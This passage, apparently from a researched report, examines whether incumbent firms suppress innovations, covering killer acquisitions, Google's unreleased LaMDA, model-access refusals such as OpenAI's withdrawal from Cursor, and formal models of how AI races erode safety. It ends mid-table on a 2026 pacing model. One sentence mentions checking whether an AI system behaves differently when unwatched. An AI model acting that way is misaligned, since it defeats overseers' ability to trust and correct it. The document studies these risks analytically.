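The American drug company Questcor had a monopoly with Acthar, a treatment for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and didn't develop it. The FTC accused Questcor of thwarting a threat to its monopoly. In 2017 the company's new owner paid $100 million to settle the case and agreed to license Synacthen to another firm.

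To find out how common such purchases are, Cunningham and colleagues tracked 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies had started between 1989 and 2010. Their database follows drugs from early research to launch, whoever owns them. Other companies acquired about 22 per cent of the projects by buying the firms that had started them. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects were counted as overlapping, meaning that the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition in the same way.

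Companies rarely announce that they have dropped a drug, so the researchers looked for signs of work in each year, such as a new trial or patent application. After a sale, 13.4 per cent of the projects that overlapped with the buyer's own showed some activity in a given year, compared with 17.5 per cent of those that didn't overlap, a relative difference of 23.4 per cent. Nearly all of the difference came from projects on which the buyer did no further work, so the buyers were stopping projects rather than just slowing them down.

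The fall occurred mainly where the buyer had the most profit to protect. In markets with few competing drugs, overlap reduced the yearly chance of activity by 6.5 percentage points, but it made no measurable difference in more crowded markets. Buyers whose own patents had more than five years left also stopped more projects, although this result comes from a small sample and weakens under some statistical assumptions.

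To estimate how many purchases were killer acquisitions, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that overlapping purchases were of two types. In one, the buyer always stops the project. In the other, it develops the project as often as a buyer without a competing drug would. If *n* is the share of the first type, then

13.4 = (1 − *n*) × 17.5

which gives *n* = 23.4 per cent. Since 22.7 per cent of purchased projects overlapped, killer acquisitions made up 5.3 per cent of all purchases, or about 46 a year. Comparing overlapping projects with ones that nobody bought, 19.9 per cent of which showed activity, raises the estimate to 7.4 per cent, or 63 a year. The authors regard these figures as conservative, but a different calculation, based only on projects that never showed activity again, gives a minimum of 29 a year.

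The prices also suggest that some buyers hoped to avoid attention. Purchases of overlapping projects bunched just below the value at which a buyer must notify the American government, while other purchases did not. In deals up to 5 per cent below that threshold, 1.8 per cent of the drugs reached the market, compared with 9.1 per cent in deals up to 5 per cent above it. A slightly lower price shouldn't mean a much worse drug, and the same comparison around an invented threshold showed no significant difference.

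### Whether the buyers only dropped weak projects

Most drug projects fail, so perhaps the buyers closed only unpromising ones. A company with a similar drug may recognize a hopeless project sooner, or may have bought a failing firm cheaply for its staff and equipment.

Cunningham and colleagues tested several versions of this objection. If buyers were choosing the best project from each firm and dropping the rest, the effect should disappear for firms with only one project, but it was larger for those firms. If the projects were already failing, their development should have slowed before the sale, or the buyers should have paid less, but neither happened. The buyers also didn't seem to want the technology for something else, since their later drugs were chemically no closer to the purchased ones than their earlier drugs had been, and the buyers didn't cite the purchased patents more often.

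A desire to hire the staff doesn't explain the purchases either. Only 22 per cent of the purchased firms' inventors went on to work for the buyer, and those who did averaged 3.2 patents in the five years after the sale, down from 4.6 in the five years before.

None of this shows what a particular manager intended, and a buyer may still find discouraging confidential results once it owns a firm. But such results should be just as common in markets with many competitors as in those with few, and there is no reason to expect more of them in deals just below a reporting threshold. The weak-project explanation doesn't easily account for either pattern, so the drug study is good evidence that some incumbents buy competing projects to end them. It is also evidence that most don't, since more than nine in ten purchases had some other purpose.

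### Purchases by technology companies

A drug is unusually easy to suppress because whoever buys the patent on its molecule can stop everyone else from making it for years, even if every scientist on the project resigns. An AI method seldom has such protection, and staff who leave can take it with them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the technology industry is different because patent protection is weak and keeping staff is important.

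*Big Tech Acquisitions and Product Discontinuation* (Gautier and Maitry, 2024) traced what happened to 329 companies that Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company bought between 2015 and 2021. About 30 per cent of the acquired companies worked on AI or data analysis.

| What happened to the products | Share of purchases |
|---|---|
| Still on sale under their own name | 28% |
| Still on sale as part of the buyer's range | 6% |
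| No longer available, with no announcement | 45.5% |
| Buyer or target announced the end of the product | 12% |
| Unknown | 8.5% |

More than half the products disappeared, but this share isn't comparable to the drug industry's 5 to 7 per cent, because a product can disappear while its technology survives. When Apple buys a speech-recognition company and puts its software into Siri, for example, the original product is gone but the technology reaches many more people. The 40 announced closures are closer to killer acquisitions, and they were more likely when the target worked in the buyer's main line of business, as the theory predicts. Gautier and Maitry caution that these products may have failed, and that a closure years after a purchase is weak evidence of why the buyer bought the company.

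*Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025), which shares an author with the drug study, looked for suppression in the technology industry and found little. It studied more than 1,000 purchases by eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Intel. After the sale, each purchased patent received about one extra citation a year, more than double the usual rate, and most of the extra citations came from companies other than the buyer. Other inventors should have lost interest in the technology if the buyers were suppressing it. Patenting in the same fields also kept rising where further purchases followed.

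They also found that, on average, only 45 per cent of a purchased company's employees were still with the buyer three years later. The gain in citations was smaller where more employees stayed, which suggests that departing staff spread the technology. An incumbent that wanted to suppress an AI method would have to prevent departing staff from spreading it.

This evidence is limited because most of the purchased start-ups had no patents. Only 24 per cent of Google's targets held any, so a method that Google bought and suppressed would probably never have appeared in the data. European merger cases have a similar gap. *Killer Acquisitions: Evidence from European Merger Cases* (Ivaldi, Petit and Unekbas, 2023) found that no deal it reviewed led to the disappearance of the target's products. But according to Toulouse School of Economics' *Killer acquisitions in digital markets may be more hype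 than reality*, only 14 of the 387 cases in the study's initial sample had one of the five big technology companies as the buyer. The European Commission had also examined all of these deals, whereas the drug companies' suspicious purchases were concentrated among deals that regulators did not examine.

Killer acquisitions of AI companies may happen, but no study has shown that they are common. In the earlier example, buying the company and shelving its product was profitable only when the cost of finishing the product fell within a certain range. Even within that range, the buyer gets less for its money if it can't stop the staff from starting again.

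### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not release it at the time. Google had described an earlier chatbot, Meena, in a January 2020 paper and had not released that either. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had turned down several requests from Shazeer and De Freitas, who had led the work, to let outside researchers use the chatbot, build it into Google's voice assistant and offer the public a demonstration. In August 2022 Google opened a restricted version of LaMDA to people who signed up for a test app.

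Google had commercial reasons to hesitate. Advertising brought in about four-fifths of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, in 2021, much of it from clicks on links beside search results. Someone who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on anything. Each answer also cost more to produce. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

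But protecting search doesn't explain everything Google did. Google also refused to give a few outside researchers access, though doing so would hardly have reduced its advertising revenue. And while it held back the product, it published a long paper about LaMDA in January 2022 that gave the model's size and described its training. A company trying to suppress an invention would be unlikely to disclose so much of the idea behind it.

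Reputation is a better explanation for the refusals. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after users got it to post racist messages, and Meta took down its demo of the scientific model Galactica in November 2022 after three days of criticism. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean told Google's staff in December 2022 that the company had to move more cautiously than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. Alphabet's shares fell after Bard made a mistake about the space telescope, which suggests that his concern was reasonable.

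The safety concerns were also real. Google reported in its own paper that LaMDA still did worse than people at avoiding harmful statements and at keeping to claims it could support. One executive reportedly told LaMDA's developers that the chatbot didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness.

Google's response to ChatGPT helps to weigh these explanations. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI products. Bard opened to the public two months later, running on a smaller version of LaMDA, and still made things up. Google can't have solved in the four months after ChatGPT's release the problems that had kept its chatbots in the laboratory for three years, so it had lowered its standard because waiting had become more harmful to its business.

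That fits Arrow's account of a secure monopolist, which gains little from a new product and so has little reason to overrule anyone who objects to it. Concern for safety, fear of embarrassment and secure search revenue could all have favoured waiting, and Google didn't need to choose between them until a rival forced it to. No public document shows a Google manager proposing to hold LaMDA back to protect search, so the case for deliberate suppression is weak, although the search business probably made it easier for Google to be cautious.

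### AT&T and magnetic recording

Such documents do exist for AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system in the 1930s. The historian Mark Clark described them in *Suppressing Innovation* (1993), an article about Bell Laboratories, the company's research arm. By 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer there, had built a machine that answered the telephone and recorded the caller's message on magnetic tape. AT&T didn't sell it, although the company used magnetic recording in a few other products.

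The managers thought people would use the telephone less if they knew somebody might be recording them. Businessmen might stop negotiating by telephone if a recording could later embarrass them in a contract dispute, and private callers might avoid discussing delicate matters. AT&T shelved a working invention because it might damage the company's existing product, which is much closer to deliberate suppression than anything known about LaMDA.

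AT&T could delay the answering machine because it owned the network. It generally forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to their telephones, and the American regulator didn't strike down that rule until 1968. So a rival could build an answering machine but struggled to sell it.

AT&T had no such control over magnetic recording itself. The Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen invented it in the 1890s, and the German company AEG showed a tape recorder at a Berlin exhibition in 1935. An American soldier, Jack Mullin, sent two German machines home after the war, and in 1948 the Californian company Ampex began selling a recorder based on them. Google's position in 2022 was more like AT&T's in tape recording than in telephones, because OpenAI didn't need Google's permission to put a chatbot on the web.

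### Cutting off a rival's supplies

Companies that sell access to AI models can refuse to supply a competitor, and several have. The largest case so far concerns Cursor, which offers programmers a choice of models from different developers. Two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November 2026 as the end date.

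OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gave the new owner's record as the reason for cancelling its contract with Cursor. It claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Both businesses are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI also said it had to be sure customers would use its new model, Astra, within its terms. The Cursor contract allowed OpenAI to cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership, so it had to decide before seeing how SpaceX behaved. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, but it won't supply Cursor with future models during the notice period.

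*OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the consultancy IDC, emphasised competition instead. It argued that the decision strengthens OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, and makes access to models something developers can use against competitors. SpaceX had bought Cursor to compete with companies that also supplied Cursor, so it had good reason to expect that one of them might reconsider.

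The timing fits both explanations. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years and continued after Codex became a direct competitor, which suggests that the new owner mattered more than the competition. But the new owner also brought its own models and far more money, so the change of ownership made Cursor a more dangerous rival as well as a less trustworthy customer. OpenAI's treatment of other competitors would be better evidence. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot also competes with Codex, but Microsoft's licence runs to 2032, so OpenAI's continued supply there doesn't show how it would treat a trustworthy rival if it had the choice.

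An earlier dispute is a cleaner test. In June 2025, when OpenAI was expected to buy the coding start-up Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive complained that he had received less than five days' notice and had been willing to pay for the full capacity. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company was short of computing power and that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic restored access after the OpenAI deal collapsed and Cognition bought what remained of Windsurf. This suggests that Anthropic had cut access more because of the expected owner than because of the shortage of computing power.

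Anthropic also withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude in August 2025, saying OpenAI had broken its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was normal practice. Anthropic has a legitimate interest in preventing distillation, so a supplier can have a good reason to refuse access even when the refusal hurts a competitor.

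These refusals did not keep an important advance off the market. Windsurf lost one of several suppliers. Cursor still has SpaceX's models, and IDC notes that programmers can keep using supported OpenAI models inside Cursor if they pay OpenAI directly. A refusal is much more serious when the customer has no other supplier.

### Microsoft and Netscape

Netscape was in that position in the 1990s. Its web browser, Navigator, ran on many kinds of computer, and Microsoft feared that programmers would start writing software for the browser instead of for Windows. Customers could then have switched to another operating system without losing their programs. Navigator could therefore have made Microsoft's monopoly worth much less, even though it wasn't an operating system.

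In his 1999 findings in *United States v. Microsoft*, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson described a June 1995 meeting at which Microsoft tried to persuade Netscape not to compete with it in Windows browsers. After Netscape refused, Microsoft withheld technical information that Netscape needed to make Navigator work properly with Windows 95, and didn't provide it until October, about two months after Windows 95 went on sale. As a result, Netscape missed most of the Christmas season.

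Microsoft also made it hard for Netscape to reach customers. It barred computer makers from removing its browser, Internet Explorer, from Windows. It gave AOL, then the largest internet provider, a place on the Windows desktop in return for promoting Internet Explorer and distributing very few copies of Navigator. It also threatened to stop making Office for Apple's computers unless Apple made Internet Explorer its standard browser. Anyone could still download Navigator, but downloading it took a long time over a telephone line, and Netscape had lost the two cheapest ways of reaching new users.

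Microsoft argued that some of the restrictions protected its copyright and kept Windows consistent. In 2001 the appeals court rejected most of these defences and upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, although it overturned other parts of the judgment and the order to break up the company. The government had to show only that Microsoft's conduct could reasonably be expected to help preserve its monopoly by excluding an emerging threat, not that Navigator would have displaced Windows. The judges said they looked mainly at the effect of the conduct and considered intent only as a guide to its likely effect.

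On that standard, OpenAI's treatment of Cursor looks much less serious than Microsoft's treatment of Netscape. Microsoft supplied the operating system for more than 90 per cent of ordinary personal computers, so neither Netscape nor the computer makers had a realistic alternative, whereas OpenAI has several close competitors in coding models. Microsoft also used its power over other companies to keep them from working with Netscape, but OpenAI hasn't told anyone else not to supply Cursor.

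Microsoft weakened Netscape, which AOL agreed to buy in 1998, but it had less success suppressing the idea of writing software for the web. Programmers went on to write it, and Google became one of the largest companies in the world by doing so.

### When suppression could last

Suppression is most likely to work when few other teams could find the same advance. Suppose each rival team has a 10 per cent chance of finding it in any year. The chance that it stays hidden for five years is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, with one such team, and 0.9²⁵, or about 7 per cent, with five. The Economist counted 29 new research companies, on top of the large developers, so an incumbent in 2026 should probably expect at least five such teams. The advance is more likely to stay hidden if nobody outside the company has seen it working, because rivals may then not think it worth looking for. But the incumbent may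 not recognise its value either, as Google's managers arguably didn't with LaMDA.

Having more incumbents doesn't necessarily protect a challenger from a killer acquisition. Each incumbent would prefer that another pay for the acquisition, but in Cunningham and colleagues' model, the chance that at least one buys still rises with the number of possible buyers, even without coordination. The purchase won't stop the next team, though, unless the buyer also controls something every team needs.

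For AT&T that was the telephone network, and for Microsoft it was Windows. In AI the nearest equivalent is computing power. An incumbent that rents computers to a challenger could raise the price, ration the supply or end the contract, and a training run that stops halfway is worth very little. But Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and many smaller firms all rent out computers, and they would break competition law if they agreed to refuse a customer. Nvidia has more power as the main supplier of AI chips, though Google and Amazon design their own. A single supplier could therefore delay a challenger for some months, most easily when chips are scarce, but it would struggle to stop one whose investors were willing to pay another supplier.

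An American incumbent would also need to have no capable rival abroad. AT&T could keep answering machines out of American homes, but it had no influence over AEG. Since 2022, the United States government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, a far stronger restriction than any company could impose, yet Chinese developers have still released models only months behind the American leaders. If Google bought an American start-up and shelved its method, DeepSeek could still discover and publish it, and Google could then do little except use it too.

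## How a race can lower safety: the basic model

Buying, copying, overtaking and suppressing all change how many developers remain or how far apart they are. The simplest formal account of how these changes affect safety is a model that Armstrong and colleagues released in 2013 and published in *AI & Society* in 2016.

### The set-up

In the model, *n* teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

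A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number µ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes all of them. At µ = 10, dropping every precaution makes up for only a tenth of the skill gap between them. Most of the figures below use µ = 1, where skipping precautions helps a team a lot, so they are useful for comparing situations but aren't forecasts.

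Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. Real teams might reach one gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. In this case, all the teams face the same decision and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*.

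Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε*es*/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. This costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

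*es*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution and *s* is 1.

Adding a rival makes a team less likely to win, and the team's precautions only matter if it wins. With two teams, each team's precautions matter half the time, and with five they matter a fifth of the time. A small cut in precautions still improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount, so teams cut more. At µ = 1 and *e* = 1, safety falls from 0.5 with two teams to 0.2 with five, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to 80 per cent.

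### Why information usually raises the risk

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', it chooses

*s* = *c* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1))

again up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams take more care because they can afford to. But with two teams and *e* = 1, safety is only *c*/2, so even the strongest possible team takes no more care than a team that knows nothing.

This happens because the scores bunch together when stronger teams take more precautions. If every team takes the same precautions, the scores span a range of width 1. If stronger teams take more, they give up half their advantage, and the scores span a range of width 0.5. A small cut in safety is then twice as likely to move a team ahead of its rival. The winner's average capability is two-thirds, so its average safety is one-third and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent.

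If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Call that gap Δ. To beat a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can take precautions up to the point where these two values are equal, which gives

*s* = Δ/*e*

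up to a maximum of 1. A gap of 0.3 allows the leader a safety level of 0.3 when *e* is 1, or 0.6 when *e* is 0.5. The average gap between the top two teams is µ/(*n* + 1), so extra teams tend to make the race closer.

At µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
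| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, safety is highest when teams don't know how they compare with their rivals. A team without this information must weigh the average benefit of cutting precautions against the average risk. A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning with its precautions in place, so it has less to lose by dropping them. A leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead.

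Depending on enmity and µ, a race can be safer when teams know everyone's capabilities or when they know only their own. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, it is safer for them to know everyone's. A leader more than 0.5 ahead can then take every precaution, which happens a quarter of the time. When teams know only their own capabilities, no team's safety exceeds 0.67.

When skill matters more, the order reverses. At µ = 4, with two teams and *e* = 1, the risk is 8 per cent under private knowledge and 23 per cent under public knowledge. Public knowledge is riskier here because even two very strong teams will cut corners if they are close in skill, whereas under private knowledge a careless winner must be a weak team that happened to face only weaker ones.

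Extra teams can also lower the risk. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, having more teams makes it less likely that all of them are weak. At *e* = 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ is above about 3.8. The risk at that point is only about 5 per cent, so extra teams help only in races that are already fairly safe. At µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent.

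### What the model implies for an incumbent's response

If nobody knows who is ahead and *e* is 1, a purchase that reduces five teams to four lowers the risk only from 80 to 75 per cent. Going from four teams to three lowers it to 67 per cent, and going from three to two lowers it to 50 per cent. A single remaining team would have nobody to beat, so it would take every precaution. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last few purchases. If all 29 of the new research companies that The Economist counted were serious competitors, buying one of them would make almost no difference to the risk.

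Which company the incumbent buys matters much more when capabilities are public. As an invented example, suppose the challenger's capability is 0.8, the incumbent's is 0.5 and a third developer's is 0.4, with *e* = 1.

| Incumbent's response | Capabilities afterwards | Gap at the top | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Buys the challenger and uses the advance | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
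| Copies most of the advance | 0.8, 0.75, 0.4 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Overtakes the challenger | 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Buys the challenger and shelves the advance | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.1 | 90% |

The purchase helps here because it removes the runner-up. If the third developer had bought the challenger instead, the gap would have stayed at 0.3. The purchase would help more if the incumbent's computing power made the combined company stronger than the challenger was on its own.

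Copying is the most dangerous response in the table because it leaves two companies almost level. Shelving the advance also raises the risk, since the two remaining developers are closer together than the challenger and the incumbent were. But the model does not include time, so the table omits a possible benefit of shelving. If shelving the advance delayed powerful AI by several years, researchers might use the time to make it safer.

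The gap has different effects in other models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when rival states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. According to the summary in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), it finds that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. So the table's ranking of copying against doing nothing isn't settled, particularly for bitter rivals.

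Copying might also reduce the risk if it were instant and complete. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers AI laboratories that publish every finding about capabilities at once. No laboratory can then get ahead by moving faster, because its rivals advance with it, so all of them slow to the speed they would have chosen together. In the basic model, by contrast, copying brings the teams level before the race is decided, and each can still win by cutting its own precautions. Actual copying takes months, so the front-runner still has a reason to race. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, which could read the published findings.

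### How much enmity companies have

The earlier example gives a rough idea of the enmity between two companies. At a development cost of 20, the incumbent earned 110 if it owned and used the advance and 30 if the challenger launched it. If a disaster would leave the incumbent with nothing, its enmity is (110 − 30)/110, or 0.73. The challenger earned nothing if the incumbent had the advance, so its enmity is 1, which means that on profit alone it has no reason to prefer the incumbent's success to a disaster.

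Most people would consider a disaster much worse than a failed business. If the incumbent's managers counted a disaster as a loss of 1,000, enmity would fall to 80/1,110, or about 0.07. For two teams with that level of enmity and µ = 1, the risk is 0 if neither team knows either team's capability and about 7 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. The disagreement about how dangerous a commercial race would be is therefore partly about whether managers take a possible catastrophe as seriously as losing.

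The risk is still 38 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, even though the teams barely mind losing. A team that took slightly more care would make a disaster more likely, because the scores are so close together that it would lose to a weaker and less careful team. This result depends on the highest score always winning, however small the difference.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues remove that certainty. They study two states rather than two companies, and give state *i* the following chance of beating state *j*:

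exp(*mk*ᵢ) / (exp(*mk*ᵢ) + exp(*mk*ⱼ))

Here *k* is capability minus safety, as before, and *m* is a parameter called decisiveness. At *m* = 0, each state is equally likely to win. As *m* grows, the outcome approaches that of the basic model, where the state with the higher *k* is certain to win. At *m* = 6, for example, a state with a lead of 0.1 in *k* wins about 65 per cent of the time. When luck affects the outcome, the trap disappears, and states with almost no enmity take full precautions.

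When states know nothing about capabilities, or know only their own, the risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. This is because cutting precautions is more tempting when it is more likely to change the result. Ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing one's own capability. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is high, but safer in a less decisive race, mainly because states that are far apart in capability compete less. In one worked case, with µ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, the order reverses at *m* = 6.

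The missile race of the 1950s illustrates how private information can be dangerous. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build intercontinental missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had 4. The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the path to a bomb was much clearer, and the American project later tested one despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence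 for it.

For AI, decisiveness depends on the kind of advance. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one, which fits the steady scaling of language models. It would be lower if success depended on an unexpected idea of the sort Goertzel was looking for. Today's developers fall between the model's private and public knowledge cases, because they publish test scores for released models but often keep their newest systems to themselves. The safest case is the one in which teams don't know even their own capabilities, and it describes the industry less well than it did in 2013.

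### One prize, and a disaster only the winner can cause

The basic model gives one team the whole prize. This would be reasonable if the first general AI gave its owner the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom described. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung, 2025) argues that such an advantage is far from certain. A report from the research institute RAND contrasts the possibility of a permanent lead with the view that rivals would catch up by investing and imitating, as they have with earlier technologies. Google's recovery after ChatGPT fits the view that leads erode, and coming second was far from ruinous for the company.

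If a losing team can still earn a good living, it has less enmity, which lowers the risk. But a shared market doesn't end the race. In Gan's model, each laboratory keeps its own business if there is no catastrophe, but the laboratories also compete for a prize worth half the industry's total value. When there are three laboratories, a laboratory one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time. Any laboratory can cause the catastrophe, not just the winner.

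| Laboratories | Share of computing power spent on making models more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95%, the most the model allows | 81% |

Gan calibrated the model by assuming the figures for three laboratories, so the pattern in the table is more informative than the exact values. The table also assumes that adding a laboratory doesn't make the industry more dangerous at a given speed. If each laboratory does add a danger of its own, laboratories may spend a smaller share on capabilities as their number grows, but total risk still rises with each added laboratory in all the cases Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five.

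Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser affect the risk, because a state may run several dangerous tests before anyone wins. For two teams that know nothing about capabilities, with µ = 1, *e* = 1 and no luck, their formula lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.25 if the winner and loser contribute equally to the risk. The risk therefore rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Each team's precautions slow only that team, but both teams share the benefit. The basic model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, so it probably understates the danger.

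### Whether safety always costs speed

In the basic model, every precaution slows a team down, but some safety work has the opposite effect. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers made it less likely to be offensive and also more useful. Customers are more willing to buy a product they trust, and a visible failure can be expensive, as Google found with Bard.

These incentives are strongest for faults that customers notice. They are much weaker for precautions against a rare catastrophe, such as spending two extra months checking whether an AI system would behave differently when nobody was watching. If the system turns out to be safe, customers will notice only the delay. The basic model describes these precautions better than it describes work on everyday faults, so a company's good record on everyday faults is weak evidence of how it would handle the rarer danger.

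### Dividing the same resources among more firms

The basic model also fixes each team's capability in advance, whereas a real company can buy more computing power or move researchers from safety to product development. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead lets firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they shift some of them from safety to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and a catastrophe is more likely when it does.

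They also find that above a critical number of firms, each firm expects to lose from the race to AGI rather than benefit, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well compete and hope to win. This could help explain why some developers warn about AI while spending billions on it. A company in this position could sincerely support rules that slowed everyone down.

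The same critical number of firms determines how extra resources affect safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they can spend more on both speed and safety. In a crowded market, it makes a catastrophe more likely. In the deals described earlier, an incumbent that buys a challenger reduces the number of firms, while one that takes a minority stake, as Microsoft and Amazon did in OpenAI, gives the challenger more computing power and leaves the number unchanged. In a crowded market, the stake could increase the danger even if the incumbent never asked the challenger to hurry.

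An extra competitor isn't necessarily dangerous if it has different aims. UChicago Harris reports that a government-sponsored project designed to put safety before speed could encourage private developers to be more careful. The basic model can't represent such a project because every team in it wants the same thing.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out a limitation of the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Firms in both models decide only once, so a company can't slow down after seeing a rival do so, or speed up again if the rival breaks its word.

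## Whether rivals would slow down together

A developer that fears a race can slow down and see whether its rivals do the same, but the basic race model doesn't allow for this. In two economic models from 2026, developers choose their speed, and a disaster ruins every developer, whoever causes it. Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms that can watch each other would hold back without an outside authority. Gan calculates how much faster several labs develop than they would under a common rule, and explains why.

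### Two firms and a safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. No disaster can occur while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster may strike at any time, at a rate called the hazard, and would permanently end both firms' profits. Two firms are pacing when they advance together along the threshold at speed *g*, and they then run no risk.

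A firm's profit is *e*^(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. Since α is larger than β, equal advances in capability raise both firms' profits. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that capability is measured in years of full-speed work, α is 0.3, β is 0.2, *r* is 15 per cent a year and *g* is 0.5, and that the hazard is 10 per cent a year anywhere above the threshold. A steady course is then worth 1 / (*r* + hazard − growth in profit), in years of current profit. If both firms pace, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year with no hazard, which is worth 10 years of profit. If both race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year, but the hazard reduces the value to 6.7 years.

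| | Rival always paces | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm always paces | 10 | 3.3 |
| Firm always races | 20 | 6.7 |

Pacing is possible in this model because firms can respond to each other. If they had to choose once and for all, both would race, because each does better by racing whatever its rival does. But a firm gets 20 only if its rival keeps pacing while falling further behind. A rival that sees the move will start racing too, and the firm that raced first will end up with 6.7 instead of 10.

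### How the hazard decides the outcome

Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together when

hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

which is 5 per cent a year in the example. Below that level, no equilibrium keeps two level firms pacing along the threshold. A firm that races from the threshold gets at least the value of racing together, however its rival responds, so it would break any agreement that was worth less.

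A second cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, or 15 per cent. Above it, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while, even if it knows its rival will never stop racing. The slowdown removes all the danger until the rival catches up, which is worth more than the ground the leader loses, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

| Hazard per year | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Possible equilibria |
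|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing |
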